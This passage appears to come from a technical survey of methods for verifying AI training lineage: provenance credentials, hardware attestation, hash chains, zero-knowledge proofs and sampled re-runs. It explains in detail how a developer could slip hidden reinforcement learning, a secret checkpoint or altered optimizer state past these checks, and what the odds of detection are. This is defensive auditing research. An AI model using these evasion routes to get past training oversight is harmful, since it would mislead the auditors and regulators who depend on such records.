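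For a fine-tuned model or an adapter, C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* requires two ingredients, the base model and the fine-tuning dataset. Under the guidance, each checkpoint saved during training should also have its own credential, with the previous checkpoint and the training dataset as ingredients. In the seven-node example, C's credential would contain the digests of B and of the data used between B and C, and anyone could follow such links back towards A.

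C2PA considers a credential for the final model alone valid if intermediate checkpoints don't exist or won't be released. Developers release few of the thousands of checkpoints from a large run, so they could follow the guidance and still publish a lineage graph with very few nodes.

The verifier also has to trust whoever signed the credential. A digest shows which file the signer named as the base model, but not that training started from it. The developer in the example could list E as an ingredient of F, with E's correct digest, and leave out H. C2PA does let developers add evidence about the software and hardware they used, and *Atlas* makes such evidence central.

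*Atlas* is a framework from Intel Labs that tries to record training steps as they happen, so that a verifier doesn't have to depend on the developer's description. It runs the training program in a trusted execution environment. This is a hardware feature that isolates a program from the rest of the computer, including its administrator, and can sign a statement of which software is running. Recording one training step works as follows:

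1. Software called the attestation client hashes every dataset and model that goes into the step.
2. The client checks the computing environment, then monitors the program and records its settings and changes to the weights.
3. When the step ends, the client hashes the outputs and writes a record of the inputs, outputs and environment. It signs this record, called an attestation, with a key generated by the protected hardware.
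4. The attestation also contains the digest of each verified input's own attestation, which links the step to the ones before it.
5. The client sends the attestation to a public log that is similar to Sigstore's.

A verifier first checks the signatures and file digests, then checks that the recorded software and operations were the expected ones. Finally, it follows the links back as far as its own policy requires.

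This would make the hidden run harder to conceal. If the fine-tuning that produced F ran under *Atlas*, the client would record H as the input, because H is the checkpoint that the program read. The verifier would expect E's digest and find H's. The developer could still claim that H was a model from elsewhere, unless the verifier's policy requires an unbroken chain of attestations back to an approved starting point. The developer could also run the fine-tuning outside *Atlas*, but then F would have no attestation.

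*Atlas* moves much of the trust from the developer to other parties. Spoczynski and colleagues treat developers, cloud providers and model hubs as possible adversaries. They assume that the hardware has no known vulnerabilities, participants manage their keys properly, and the operators of the log and the verifiers are honest. They also exclude physical attacks on the hardware. This exclusion is significant when auditing a large developer, which may own the machines and have unlimited physical access to them.

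The tests so far are small. Spoczynski and colleagues fine-tuned BERT (a language model from 2018) and a model that ranks search results. *Atlas* slowed training by less than 8%, mostly because writing the manifests took time. Their prototype uses Intel TDX, which protects programs running on a CPU, and they identify GPU support as a remaining difficulty. Nearly all training of large language models runs on GPUs, often thousands at once, so an *Atlas* record of such a run would also need trustworthy evidence from those GPUs.

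## Hash chains and Merkle commitments over a run

*Atlas* links training steps by including the digest of one attestation in the next. A developer can do the same for every segment of a run, without protected hardware, by keeping a hash chain, which is a sequence of records that each contain the digest of the previous one.

### The fields of a record

A useful record lets a verifier repeat the segment and connects it to the segments on either side. For segment $i$, it needs these fields:

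| Symbol | Field | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| $h_{i-1}$ | Digest of the previous record | Fixes the record's place in the sequence |
| $w_i$, $s_i$ | Merkle roots of the weights and optimizer state at the start | Identify the state from which a verifier would re-run the segment |
| $w'_i$, $s'_i$ | The same two roots at the end | Identify the result the re-run should reach |
| $d_i$ | Merkle root of the batches, in order | Fixes the training data |
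| $c_i$ | Digest of the code and configuration | Fixes the training objective, learning rate, number formats and so on |
| $z_i$ | Random seed | Fixes random choices such as shuffling |

The record's own digest covers all of them:

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1} \,\|\, w_i \,\|\, s_i \,\|\, w'_i \,\|\, s'_i \,\|\, d_i \,\|\, c_i \,\|\, z_i)$$

A Merkle root for the weights lets the developer later reveal a single tensor and prove that it belonged to the checkpoint. With SHA-256 and a 32-byte seed, each record takes 256 bytes. The roughly 4,400 segments of the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model would need about 1.1 MB of records, compared with about 2 petabytes for the checkpoints.

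To find out whether a segment used reinforcement learning, a verifier would look at the training objective in its configuration. The developer has to hand over the configuration, and the verifier checks it against $c_i$.

Published formats have some of these fields. The ledger in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) lists the step number, the documents in the batch, the model's validation scores and a commitment to the weights, but not the optimizer state. The data commitment in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) also covers preprocessing, licences and limits on how much each source may contribute.

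### Changing an earlier checkpoint

The last three links of the seven-node example form a small chain, with one record each for mid-training (D to E), fine-tuning (E to F) and quantisation (F to G). Suppose the developer publishes the digest of record 3 and later replaces F with a different checkpoint, F*. The digests below are invented and shortened to four characters.

| Record | Original contents | Original digest | Contents after the swap | New digest |
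|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | previous 7c1e, D to E | 41b0 | previous 7c1e, D to E | 41b0 |
| 2 | previous 41b0, E to F | e93d | previous 41b0, E to F* | 88c2 |
| 3 | previous e93d, F to G | 05fa | previous 88c2, F* to G | d617 |

Record 1 stays the same because it comes before the change. Record 2 gets a new digest, but record 3 still contains the old one, e93d, which no longer matches any record. If the developer updated record 3 to fix this, every later record would have to change too, and record 3's digest would no longer match the published 05fa.

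A chain proves the order of its records but not their dates, since a developer could write the whole chain after training ended. To show when the records were made, the developer has to deposit the latest digest with someone else early in the run and regularly after that. One option is an append-only log, which *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026) suggests for dataset commitments.

Proving that an early record belongs to a long chain takes more data than it would with a Merkle tree. If only the last digest of a 4,400-record chain is public, the developer has to hand over every record after the one in question, up to 1.1 MB. With a Merkle tree over the records, 416 bytes would be enough. *SciCheck* combines the two structures by building a Merkle tree over the checkpoints from each epoch (one pass through the data) and adding the tree's root to a ledger when the epoch ends.

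### The continuity rule

The digest links show that the records are in order, but not that the training was continuous. A developer could write a valid record 2 whose segment starts from weights that have nothing to do with record 1. A verifier therefore has to check three more equalities:

$$w_{i+1} = w'_i, \qquad s_{i+1} = s'_i, \qquad w'_n = \text{the root of the released weights}$$

The first two require each segment to start from the exact state where the previous one ended. The third requires the last of the $n$ records to end at the released model. The verifier can check the first two from the records alone, but has to hash the released weights as well to check the third. The last record will normally describe a conversion, since developers usually release 16-bit or smaller copies of 32-bit master weights.

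Suppose the fine-tuning really started from H, the secretly trained checkpoint in the earlier example. If record 2 gives H as its starting point, the verifier will see that it doesn't match E, where record 1 ended. The developer could instead write E in record 2, which satisfies the continuity rule but makes the record false. Only re-running the fine-tuning could expose this. Re-running segments one at a time, as *SciCheck* does, doesn't test continuity, so a verifier needs both checks.

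Some designs can check continuity only for the weights. *SciCheck* and *OVIG* record the weights at both ends of a segment but the optimizer state only at the start, so there is no recorded state from the end of the previous segment to compare it with. A developer could alter Adam's running averages between segments to push the next updates in a direction that the declared data wouldn't. *OVIG* explicitly excludes attacks on the optimizer state from its guarantees.

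### From a chain to a graph

To extend the chain to a lineage graph, the developer replaces the single field for the previous record with a list. A record with $k$ parents contains the digests of all $k$ parent records, the operation that combined them and any settings:

$$h = H(k \,\|\, h_{p_1} \,\|\, \dots \,\|\, h_{p_k} \,\|\, \text{operation} \,\|\, \text{other fields})$$

The continuity rule now applies to every link. D is the average of B and C, so its record contains the digests of B's and C's records and gives each checkpoint a weight of one half. The verifier checks that the two inputs match the end states in those records. If it has both checkpoints, it can also recompute the average.

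A fork needs no new field, since two or more records can include the same parent digest. For example, the records of both C and D include B's digest. The graph can't contain a loop, because a record can include only digests that already exist.

The digest of G's record fixes all of G's declared ancestors, back to A. It doesn't cover other branches. If the developer separately trained another copy of E, that copy's record would contain the digest of E's record, but no record in G's ancestry would include the copy. A developer who wants to commit to the whole graph has to log the records on every branch, not just the one that ended in a release.

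### What the first record must fix

The first record has no predecessor, so the verifier can't use the continuity rule to check its starting weights. The record has to establish them instead as either a random initialisation that the verifier can reproduce or a named parent.

For a random initialisation, the record should contain the seed and the program that turns the seed into weights. The verifier runs the program, hashes the output and compares it with $w_1$. It should also check that the program is short, because a long one could contain trained weights and output them. Ideally, the seed comes from the verifier or a public source of randomness after the developer has committed to the program. The record should also fix the initial optimizer state, which for Adam is all zeros.

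A commitment to the starting weights doesn't show that they were untrained. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* starts its ledger with a commitment to "randomly initialized parameters", but a trained model's digest looks just as random as an untrained model's.

If training starts from an existing model, the first record should include that model's digest and, where one exists, the record of the run that produced it. In *OVIG*, the customer publishes a commitment to the initial model before the provider begins. The chain's guarantee then starts at that parent, so even a perfect record of fine-tuning an open model does not show whether the open model itself went through reinforcement learning.

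### *Training Witnesses*: a record for every update

Liu and Sharma built a working system of this kind and released it in September 2026. It writes one record for every update, not one for every segment. The root record contains digests of the initial weights and optimizer state and of the training step, which is the function that turns the current state and a batch into the next state. A separate program, the attestor, runs next to the training code and records each update as follows:

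1. Before the update, the attestor computes short summaries, called sketches, of the weights and optimizer state, and hashes the batch.
2. The training code performs the update, and the attestor sketches the new state.
3. The attestor derives a random number from the previous record and the new sketches. If the number falls below a threshold, which selected about 1% of updates in the tests, it replays the update using the declared training step. It then compares the sketch of the weights, the entire optimizer state and one randomly chosen weight.
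4. The attestor adds the digest of the previous record, signs the result and replaces its signing key. Each key signs only one record.

The training code can't predict which updates the attestor will replay, because the random number depends on sketches of the finished update. A developer also can't keep restarting until the draws are favorable, because the verifier allows one attempt per session and counts an aborted run as a failure.

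The verifier checks the signatures and replay results, and confirms that each update starts with the weights and optimizer state that the previous update produced. It also checks that the released checkpoint appears in the record. It doesn't repeat any training, and because it can check records as they arrive, it never has to store the whole chain.

#### How the weight sketch works

Hashing billions of weights at every update would slow training, so the attestor multiplies each weight matrix by a fixed, much narrower matrix $Q$ and hashes the product. Changing one weight usually changes the product, so a developer who wants to alter the weights without changing the product has to make several changes that cancel out.

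If a row has three weights and $Q$ is the single column $(1, 2, 2)/3$, changing any one weight changes the row's product with $Q$. Adding 2 to the first weight and subtracting 1 from the second leaves the product the same, because $2 \times 1 - 1 \times 2 = 0$. In general, if $Q$ has $l$ columns, a change that leaves the product the same must alter at least $l + 1$ weights in every row it affects. For a row of 4,096 weights and a $Q$ with 41 columns, that is at least 42 weights. Liu and Sharma prove this for exact arithmetic and rely on experiments for rounding on real hardware.

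They also attacked the sketch directly. Starting from a 100-million-parameter model, they used an optimizer to look for weight changes that would alter the model's output on chosen text without changing the sketch. The sketch still detected every change that meaningfully affected the output.

#### Tests and overheads

Liu and Sharma tested the system on GPT-style language models with 100 million to 2 billion parameters. When the 2.02-billion-parameter model was split across two GPUs, training with the system took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory as training without it. The overhead is low partly because the system copies data while the GPUs are waiting for each other. In a short test with the smallest model, the training loss was identical with and without the system.

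In further tests, they inserted, removed or replaced training data. The system caught these changes with near certainty when enough data was altered to poison a model, even though it replayed only 1% of updates. The altered data was spread evenly over the run, so it affected many updates, and the attestor was likely to replay at least one of them.

Detection is less likely when a developer concentrates the cheating in fewer updates. If each update has a 1% chance of being replayed, a verifier has a 95% chance of catching the cheating only when about 300 updates are false. The 40 reinforcement-learning steps of the K2 Team's search specialist, disguised as ordinary updates, would have a 33% chance of being caught. A developer could also do the hidden training elsewhere and insert its entire effect as one false update, which would go unnoticed 99% of the time. Catching a single false update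 reliably would require replaying nearly every update in the run.

A developer can also keep the training step secret from the verifier, who needs only its digest to check that it stayed the same. But the verifier would have to see the step itself to rule out reinforcement learning. The system measures the size of the compiled step, because a large program could contain undeclared training data.

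#### Trusting the attestor

The guarantees hold only if the developer can't forge the attestor's behaviour, extract its code or modify it without invalidating the record. In the formal proofs, a cryptographic proof that the attestor ran correctly would ensure this. The actual system instead uses an obfuscated program, which is faster and hides its keys from the machine's owner. A developer who extracted those keys could sign any history.

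Liu and Sharma call this an engineering assumption. As a small test, they gave the software to a coding agent running Kimi K3 and asked it to produce a valid but false record, which it had failed to do after eight hours. That is some evidence that the assumption holds for a public leaderboard of research models, the first use they propose. It is much weaker evidence that the assumption holds for a large developer with months to study the program and full control of the computers it runs on.

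Liu and Sharma also assume that the verifier, who has access to the starting state, would find any large amount of hidden information by inspecting it. That is reasonable for reproducible random weights. But if the run starts from a private checkpoint, inspecting its billions of weights won't show whether the checkpoint has already been through reinforcement learning.

### A zero-knowledge design for pre-training

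A zero-knowledge proof shows that a computation on committed data was correct without revealing the data. It could remove the need to trust an attestor. According to *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026), existing systems can prove that each training update was correct and fold the proofs into one certificate for the whole run. Fine-tuning is the natural place to start, because a developer can train a small adapter and leave the large base model fixed.

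Peigné, Nguyen and Wang (2026), in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, propose a design for verifying pre-training at the largest scale. They cite an earlier estimate that proving a training run would take about 500,000 times as much compute as the training. Existing proof systems also convert the model to fixed-point numbers, so they prove a slightly different computation from the one the GPUs performed.

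Peigné and colleagues avoid most of this overhead by having GPUs do the training as usual and proving only samples of it. The proof program checks the sampled values against earlier commitments, using the same floating-point rules as the GPU. They estimate that this reduces the overhead by about five orders of magnitude.

#### Commitments before and during the run

Before training, the developer publishes one digest covering the training specification, the dataset and the initial weights. The specification describes a complete training step and stays private. During training, the GPUs hash six arrays of numbers in every layer at every step. These go into a chain whose entry for step $t$ is, apart from a fixed label,

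$$a_t = H(a_{t-1} \,\|\, C_t \,\|\, n_t \,\|\, t)$$

$C_t$ commits to the weights, optimizer state and other values at step $t$, and $n_t$ is a keyed hash of the data the machines sent each other. A device on the network cables, ideally one the auditor owns, computes $n_t$. Without this outside evidence, a developer could invent a consistent set of commitments for a run that never happened.

The auditor signs the final entry before revealing the random seed that selects which steps to check. Storage makes this difficult for a long run. For a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, one copy of the weights takes 810 GB, and the design keeps only the last 100 steps, or 81 TB. So the developer would need to replay steps exactly from saved checkpoints, or the auditor would have to freeze and check the run one window at a time before the developer deletes anything.

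#### Three kinds of proof

The first proof comes at initialisation. The auditor picks random examples from the committed dataset. The developer runs one full training step on them from the committed initial weights and proves that the step followed the specification. This ties the paperwork to a computation on real hardware, but it doesn't show where the initial weights came from. Peigné and colleagues leave that for a later version, which would need exact public rules for generating and storing random weights.

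The developer produces step proofs during or after the run. The auditor chooses a step, an array and a random set of entries. The developer then reloads the weights, repeats the computation and proves that the chosen entries are correct. With 4,605 entries, an error affecting at least 1% of the array has at most about a $10^{-20}$ chance of going undetected, since $0.99^{4605} \approx 10^{-20}$. The proofs also apply the continuity rule inside the model, so the output of each layer must match the input of the next.

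The third kind is a standing attestation, a promise the developer makes at the start that every later step proof has to respect. If the promise is a limit on total compute, each proof adds the step's compute to a running total and checks that the total is still below the limit. Peigné and colleagues say a developer could also promise that the run contains no reinforcement-learning phase.

That promise would apply only to the run in the chain, and sampling limits how well an auditor could enforce it. The security analysis uses 1,000 sampled steps. If a developer altered 40 steps out of 450,000, the sample would have only about an 8.5% chance of including any of them. Adding 40 extra steps would be riskier for the developer than altering existing ones, because the network device would count more exchanges between machines than the chain has steps.

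#### Estimated cost

Peigné and colleagues estimate costs for a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B with a training budget of $100 million. They give this example of an audit, with proofs running on 1,024 GPUs:

| What one proof covers | Time per proof | Number of proofs | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operation, such as a matrix multiplication | 20 seconds | 10,000 | $120,000 |
| One layer, forward or backward | 1.8 minutes | 500 | $30,000 |
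| Six consecutive layers, forward or backward | 11 minutes | 100 | $36,000 |
| A full training step | 7 hours | 10 | $140,000 |

The total of $326,000 is about a third of a percent of the budget. Changes to the training itself would cost about $2 million to $10 million, mostly because the GPUs would have to produce exactly the same result every time. In tests with a 7-billion-parameter Llama model on eight GPUs, that requirement slowed training by 1.6% for short sequences and 8.2% for longer ones.

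The real figure could be higher. Large runs often split each layer across the GPUs in one machine, and the available ways of making communication between those GPUs repeatable cut its bandwidth by 64% to 89%. Peigné and colleagues propose custom software to avoid the loss but haven't yet tested it.

#### Dense pre-training only

The design covers only the pre-training of dense models, which use all their weights for every piece of text. It doesn't cover mixture-of-experts models such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, which use a small part of their weights at a time. Nor does it cover reinforcement learning or training across several data centres. It could attest that a pre-training run contained no reinforcement learning, but it couldn't yet verify a declared reinforcement-learning run.

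Peigné and colleagues outline how to add reinforcement learning runs. The model generates its own training data in these runs, so the developer would commit to the random seeds behind each attempt at a task and prove that the model produced it. If another trained model grades the attempts, that grader would have its own commitment, which the main run's specification would cite. The record would then be a graph linking separate runs. They recommend starting with mathematics and coding tasks, where a fixed rule can grade the answers without a second model.

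The design is still a blueprint. Peigné and colleagues estimate that a deployable proof of concept would take about 36 months, or until mid-2029, compared with six to ten years for specialized verification chips. Of the 13 open problems they list, the riskiest is proving backpropagation, the calculation of the gradients, for a full language model in the GPU's own number formats. Nobody had done this when they wrote, and a fundamental obstacle to it would force them to redesign the protocol.

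The work has since received follow-up funding. In the funding application, Manifund's *Postdoc work on building affordable zero-knowledge protocols* (2026), one of the designers says the most likely failure is finding only protocols that are too expensive or too easy to attack. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* treats zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B". Its preferred plan is to check the evidence on isolated computers. Both plans use random samples from records that the developer has already committed to.

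## Re-running sampled segments to test a link

Digests can confirm that two checkpoints are the ones named in a record, but not that training turned the first into the second. To test the link from E to F in the seven-node example, a verifier must load the full checkpoint E, including its optimizer state, train it on the declared data with the declared settings, and check whether the result is F. Most schemes save compute by re-running only a sample of segments.

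### The procedure in Proof-of-Learning

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, described the procedure that many later schemes adapt. They wanted the owner of a stolen model to be able to prove who had trained it. Their method works as follows:

1. During training, the prover saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records the settings, which examples went into each batch, and a signature of those examples.
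2. The prover encrypts this record for the verifier, signs it and publishes it, ideally with a timestamp.
3. The verifier checks the starting weights. Random weights must pass a statistical test of whether they came from the declared distribution, and weights from an earlier model need a proof of their own.
4. For each epoch, the verifier measures how far the weights moved between successive checkpoints and selects the few largest moves.
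5. The verifier re-runs the $k$ steps behind each of these moves. It accepts the proof if every result is close enough to the saved checkpoint.

In experiments with two image classifiers, the test in step 3 was sensitive enough that the smaller one failed after an average of seven training updates and the larger one failed after a single update.

Checking the segments with the largest weight changes works well in an ownership dispute, because a forger who lacks the real training history will probably have to make a large jump somewhere. It works less well in a lineage audit, because a developer who knows the rule in advance can avoid a check by keeping the weight changes in a hidden run smaller than those in the largest honest segments. Later schemes therefore choose at least some segments at random, after the developer has committed to all of them.

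### Measuring the error

The verifier also needs a measure of "close enough". *SciCheck* compares the size of the mismatch with the distance the weights moved during the segment. If $w$ is the committed start, $w'$ the committed end and $\hat{w}$ the end that the verifier computes, the error is

$$e = \frac{\lVert \hat{w} - w' \rVert}{\lVert \hat{w} - w \rVert}$$

If the re-run moves the weights by a distance of 2 and finishes 0.01 away from the committed end, the error is 0.005. If the developer skipped the segment and committed the starting weights again as the end, the two distances are equal and the error is 1.

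Jia and colleagues instead divide by the distance between two models trained independently from different starting weights. This makes errors in short segments look small. If two such models are 100 apart, the skipped segment in the example scores 0.02 and would pass at a tolerance of 0.05.

### Why honest re-runs differ

Computers round the result of nearly every floating-point addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the last digits of the sum. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) gives an example with the numbers 10.02, 13.162813 and 0.2. Adding them in that order with 32-bit arithmetic gives a result just above 23.3828125, while adding 0.2 before 13.162813 gives exactly 23.3828125. That number is halfway between two neighboring 16-bit values, so when the results are converted to 16 bits, the first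 rounds up to 23.390625 and the second rounds down to 23.375.

A GPU splits a long sum among thousands of threads, and different GPU models split it differently. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) describes several other causes of differing results. Some programs round once when they multiply two numbers and add a third, while others round twice. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed produces different numbers on different makers' chips. Most machine-learning software has a deterministic mode, but it makes results repeatable only on the same kind of machine.

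These differences grow as training continues. When Jia and colleagues repeated single steps of an image classifier's training, the error was about 0.1% of the distance between two independently trained models. When they repeated all 78,000 steps with the same starting weights and data order, the error was 96% of that distance. Re-running short segments avoids this build-up because each re-run starts from a committed checkpoint.

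### Setting a tolerance

The tolerance has to be larger than the error of an honest re-run and smaller than the error of a false segment. In *SciCheck*, the verifier trains its own model, re-runs segments of that training, and sets the tolerance at ten times the largest error it finds. For one type of network, whose GPU operations weren't exactly repeatable, the tolerance ranged from 0.05 to 0.84. At 0.84, a segment could pass even if its committed final weights were off by most of the distance the weights moved during the segment.

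*OVIG* compares gradients instead of weights. After re-running a segment, the verifier computes the gradient for the same batch at its own final weights and at the provider's, then compares the two gradients number by number. To measure how much honest runs differ, the protocol repeats a short stretch of training on ten types of GPU from NVIDIA and AMD. It sets separate limits for small, typical and large differences, because a single overall distance could hide a large change to a few weights. It then triples these limits for safety.

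In *OVIG*'s own comparison, this method resisted attacks better than a distance check based on Proof-of-Learning. An attacker who knew the rules pushed the training of Qwen3-4B, a language model with 4 billion weights, towards chosen wrong answers as hard as each check allowed. With one-step segments, every attack failed against both checks. With 2,000-step segments, every attack succeeded against the distance check and none succeeded against *OVIG*'s.

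A tolerance can also lead to false accusations. When *OVIG* reused limits from one dataset on another, it rejected up to 1.1% of honest segments. At that rate, an audit of 29 honest segments would have about a 27% chance of rejecting at least one.

### Exact re-runs and binary search

An audit would need no tolerance if the trainer and auditor got exactly the same results. Srivastava and colleagues achieve this by controlling the rounding. The trainer computes in 64-bit arithmetic and rounds each layer's output to 32 bits, which removes most differences between GPUs. But results from two GPUs can still fall on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as in the sum above. The trainer therefore logs which way it rounded values near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way.

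The auditor repeats the entire training run, not a sample. Both parties hash the weights at regular intervals and build a Merkle tree over the digests. The audit ends if the roots match; otherwise, a binary search finds the first disputed segment.

Suppose each tree covers 1,024 checkpoints. The parties compare the digests that cover the first 512. If these match, the first disagreement is in the second half; otherwise it is in the first. They split that half in two and compare again. After ten comparisons, they have found the first checkpoint on which they disagree. A judge with little computing power can then decide who is right by re-running only the segment that leads to it from the previous checkpoint, on which they agree.

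The method gave identical results on three types of NVIDIA GPU, both for an image classifier with 23 million weights and for fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 117 million. Training took 1.2 to 1.4 times as long as usual, and auditing 1.3 to 1.7 times. The rounding logs take up about 20 MB for each GPT-2 step, so the logs for the whole fine-tuning run of roughly 2,150 steps would fill about 40 GB, although the auditor needed only about 20 of the logged choices per step.

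An honest auditor who re-runs every segment will find even a single false one. Re-running everything may be affordable for a small fine-tuning job, but for a frontier pre-training run it would mean paying for the training twice.

Donaghy and colleagues share this work among many auditors. They trained Open-1B, a language model with 1.61 billion parameters, so that anyone can repeat any step exactly on an NVIDIA GPU, an ordinary processor or an Apple computer. The training uses RepOps, a library of reproducible operations that *Verde* (2025) also describes. RepOps adds numbers in the same order on every chip and computes each random number directly from the seed and the number's position. The order of the data doesn't depend on how many machines take part. They published a checkpoint for every 100 steps and hope that volunteers will together check the whole run. They consider sampling alone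 insufficient because a few data points can plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers.

Exact re-runs are easier when the verifier has the same hardware and software as the developer. *ReplayAudit* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026), a system for auditing outsourced fine-tuning, repeated 2,100 steps bit for bit on models with 7 to 14 billion weights. Making the steps repeatable and keeping the necessary records slowed training of a 7-billion-weight model by 13% to 50%, with the largest slowdown for long texts. Verifiers may eventually not need matching chips, since *Hawkeye* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the matrix multiplications of several NVIDIA GPUs exactly on a CPU.

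### How many segments to draw

*SciCheck* measured how often re-running randomly chosen segments catches a partly invented training run. In its tests, one scientist trained a small model and a second re-ran 10 segments of 50 steps each. To cheat, the first scientist stopped training early and committed the last real checkpoint again for every remaining step. A separate check on gradient statistics added little.

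If a share $s$ of the segments is false, one random draw has a $1-s$ chance of landing on a genuine segment. The run passes only if all $k$ draws do, so

$$\Pr[\text{pass}] \le (1-s)^k$$

The inequality allows for the fact that the verifier never draws the same segment twice, which slightly lowers the chance of passing. The measured pass rates for three types of network were close to the bound:

| Share of the run that is false | Bound for 10 draws | Measured pass rate |
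|---|---|---|
| 10% | 35% | 31–49% |
| 30% | 3% | 2–4% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 0% |

The 49% came from an image classifier, for which 22 of 45 false runs passed. In 21 of them, the draws missed every false segment by chance. In the other, the verifier drew the segment in which training had stopped. The scientist had computed the first 35 of that segment's 50 steps, so the error was 0.58 instead of 1, within that verifier's tolerance of 0.65.

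By the same formula, a verifier needs 29 draws to have at least a 95% chance of catching a run that is 10% false, since $0.9^{29} \approx 0.047$. For these models, 29 re-runs would take one to four seconds. The largest had about 500,000 weights, and the K2 Team's 32-billion-parameter model has roughly 64,000 times as many.

The bound assumes that the scientist can't see any draws before committing the whole run. *SciCheck* breaks this assumption by revealing draws after each epoch. Once all ten have appeared, the scientist can safely invent the rest of the run. One proposed fix is to select each segment independently with a fixed probability, so that earlier draws give no information about later ones.

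*SciCheck* also acknowledges that its protocol doesn't yet check continuity, so a scientist could commit genuine segments from one run and submit a model from another. The design already includes the commitments needed to fix this, but the tests didn't include the public ledger that would hold them.

### What an audit costs

*OVIG* estimates costs for a fine-tuning run of one million steps that changes 24.9 million of Qwen3-4B's weights. The estimates combine times measured on one GPU with a model of the full run. A committee of five verifiers re-runs the sampled segments and decides by majority vote.

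With 2,000-step segments, the run has 500 segments. Auditing 1% of them raises total computation by 3.1%, auditing 5% (25 segments) raises it by 14.3%, and auditing 10% raises it by 28.4%. With one-step segments, a 5% audit would bring the total to more than 16 times the computation needed for training alone, because the committee would have to load and authenticate 50,000 separate starting states.

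Longer segments also save storage. Saving the trainable weights after every step would take the provider 90.60 TiB, compared with 46.48 GiB for saving them every 2,000 steps. These figures are for plain gradient descent, which has no optimizer state. Storing Adam's two running averages as well would roughly triple them.

### One false segment among 1,000

Sampling catches a run in which 10% of the segments are false more easily than one that hides a short burst of reinforcement learning. The K2 Team's search specialist needed only 40 steps of reinforcement learning, which would fit in a single 250-step segment.

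Re-running later segments wouldn't reveal the hidden training because, as Xia and colleagues explain, every later step can be a correct computation from the altered weights. In a run of 1,000 segments, only one would be false, and a random sample of 29 would have a 2.9% chance of including it.

For any number of false segments $m$ out of $N$, the exact chance that $k$ draws include at least one is

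$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-m}{k}}{\binom{N}{k}}$$

With $N = 1{,}000$, this gives:

| False segments | Chance that 29 draws include one | Draws needed for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.9% | 950 |
| 10 | 25.6% | 258 |
| 50 | 77.9% | 57 |
| 100 | 95.5% | 29 |

A verifier might improve these odds by concentrating on suspicious segments. Xia and colleagues rank steps by how unusual the reported changes in loss and weights are, then take most of the sample from the top 15%. In fine-tuning runs of a 7-billion-weight model, that top group contained 9 of 15 steps with a secretly quadrupled learning rate, but only 1 of 15 steps in which the provider had skipped the update. When they chose sample sizes to give each method at least a 90% chance of drawing a false step, guided sampling cut audit time by 49% and 67% in two learning-rate cases and raised it by 38% for skipped updates. Choosing those sample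 sizes required knowing which steps were false, which a real verifier wouldn't know. A developer could also avoid suspicion by reporting ordinary-looking values for the false segment.

Penalties can partly make up for a low chance of detection. *OVIG* requires the provider to put down a deposit, which it loses if any sampled segment fails. If the chance of detection is 2.9% and honest runs always pass, the penalty has to be more than 33 times what the developer would gain by cheating. *OVIG*'s example needs a deposit of only about $493. A frontier developer that could gain $100 million from a hidden run would have to deposit more than $3.3 billion.

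Checking continuity takes far less computation than re-running segments. The verifier only compares digests, so it can check every link in the run and is certain to find any gap.

To avoid a gap, the developer has to hide the training inside a declared segment, where a re-run could expose it. But a verifier who samples 29 segments will miss it 97.1% of the time.

### Re-running reinforcement learning

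If a developer declares no reinforcement learning, the verifier only has to re-run ordinary training segments. But if a developer declares reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, for example, the verifier would want to know whether the run included anything else. Re-running reinforcement learning segments takes more data.

In ordinary training, the data exists before the run, so the developer can commit to every batch in advance. In reinforcement learning, the current model generates new answers for each update, as in the method that *From Rollouts to Recipes* (2026) describes. The developer can't hash these answers before the run because the answers at step 20, for example, depend on the weights after step 19, which depend on all the earlier answers.

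The developer can still commit to some things in advance and add the rest as the run proceeds:

| Data | Earliest commitment | Why the verifier needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Starting weights, problems, grading program and random seeds | Before the run | To fix what the developer declared |
| Digest of the model version that wrote each answer | When that version exists | To load the right weights |
| Sampled outputs | When the model writes them | To repeat the update |
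| Environment states, such as files and search results | When the model encounters them | To reconstruct what the model was responding to |
| Rewards | After grading | To repeat the update and check the grading |

With this data, a verifier can repeat an update much as it would in ordinary training. A match shows that the update followed from the recorded answers and rewards, but not that the declared model wrote those answers, since the developer could have inserted another model's. *VST* (2026) makes a similar distinction for a system that logs the work of several AI agents. Its replay rebuilds events from the logged text and doesn't run the agents again, because they might write something different.

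Generating the same answers again is difficult partly because most systems use separate software for writing answers and for training. The two programs may divide the model among GPUs differently, so the same weights give slightly different probabilities. One different word early in an answer can change everything after it. *QaRL* (2026) reports that making the two programs' results match exactly makes the programs about half as fast on average. The system in *Different Parallelism, Same Bits* (2026) produces exact matches at the original software's speed, which could make exact re-runs much more practical.

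The model version also matters because many systems generate new answers while training continues. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that this keeps the GPUs busy but means some answers come from an older version of the model. A verifier would need that older version, so the developer has to keep it until the audit.

Environments outside the developer's control are harder to reproduce. If the model used a live search engine, the same query may return different pages by the time of the audit. The verifier can use the recorded pages to repeat the update, but without a signature from the search provider, it can't tell whether the developer altered them.

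The closest working example is *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025), which used reinforcement learning to train a 32-billion-parameter model on answers that volunteers' computers generated. Each computer had to check the SHA-256 digest of the weights it downloaded. A formula based on the computer's address and the step number chose its problems, so it couldn't pick easy ones.

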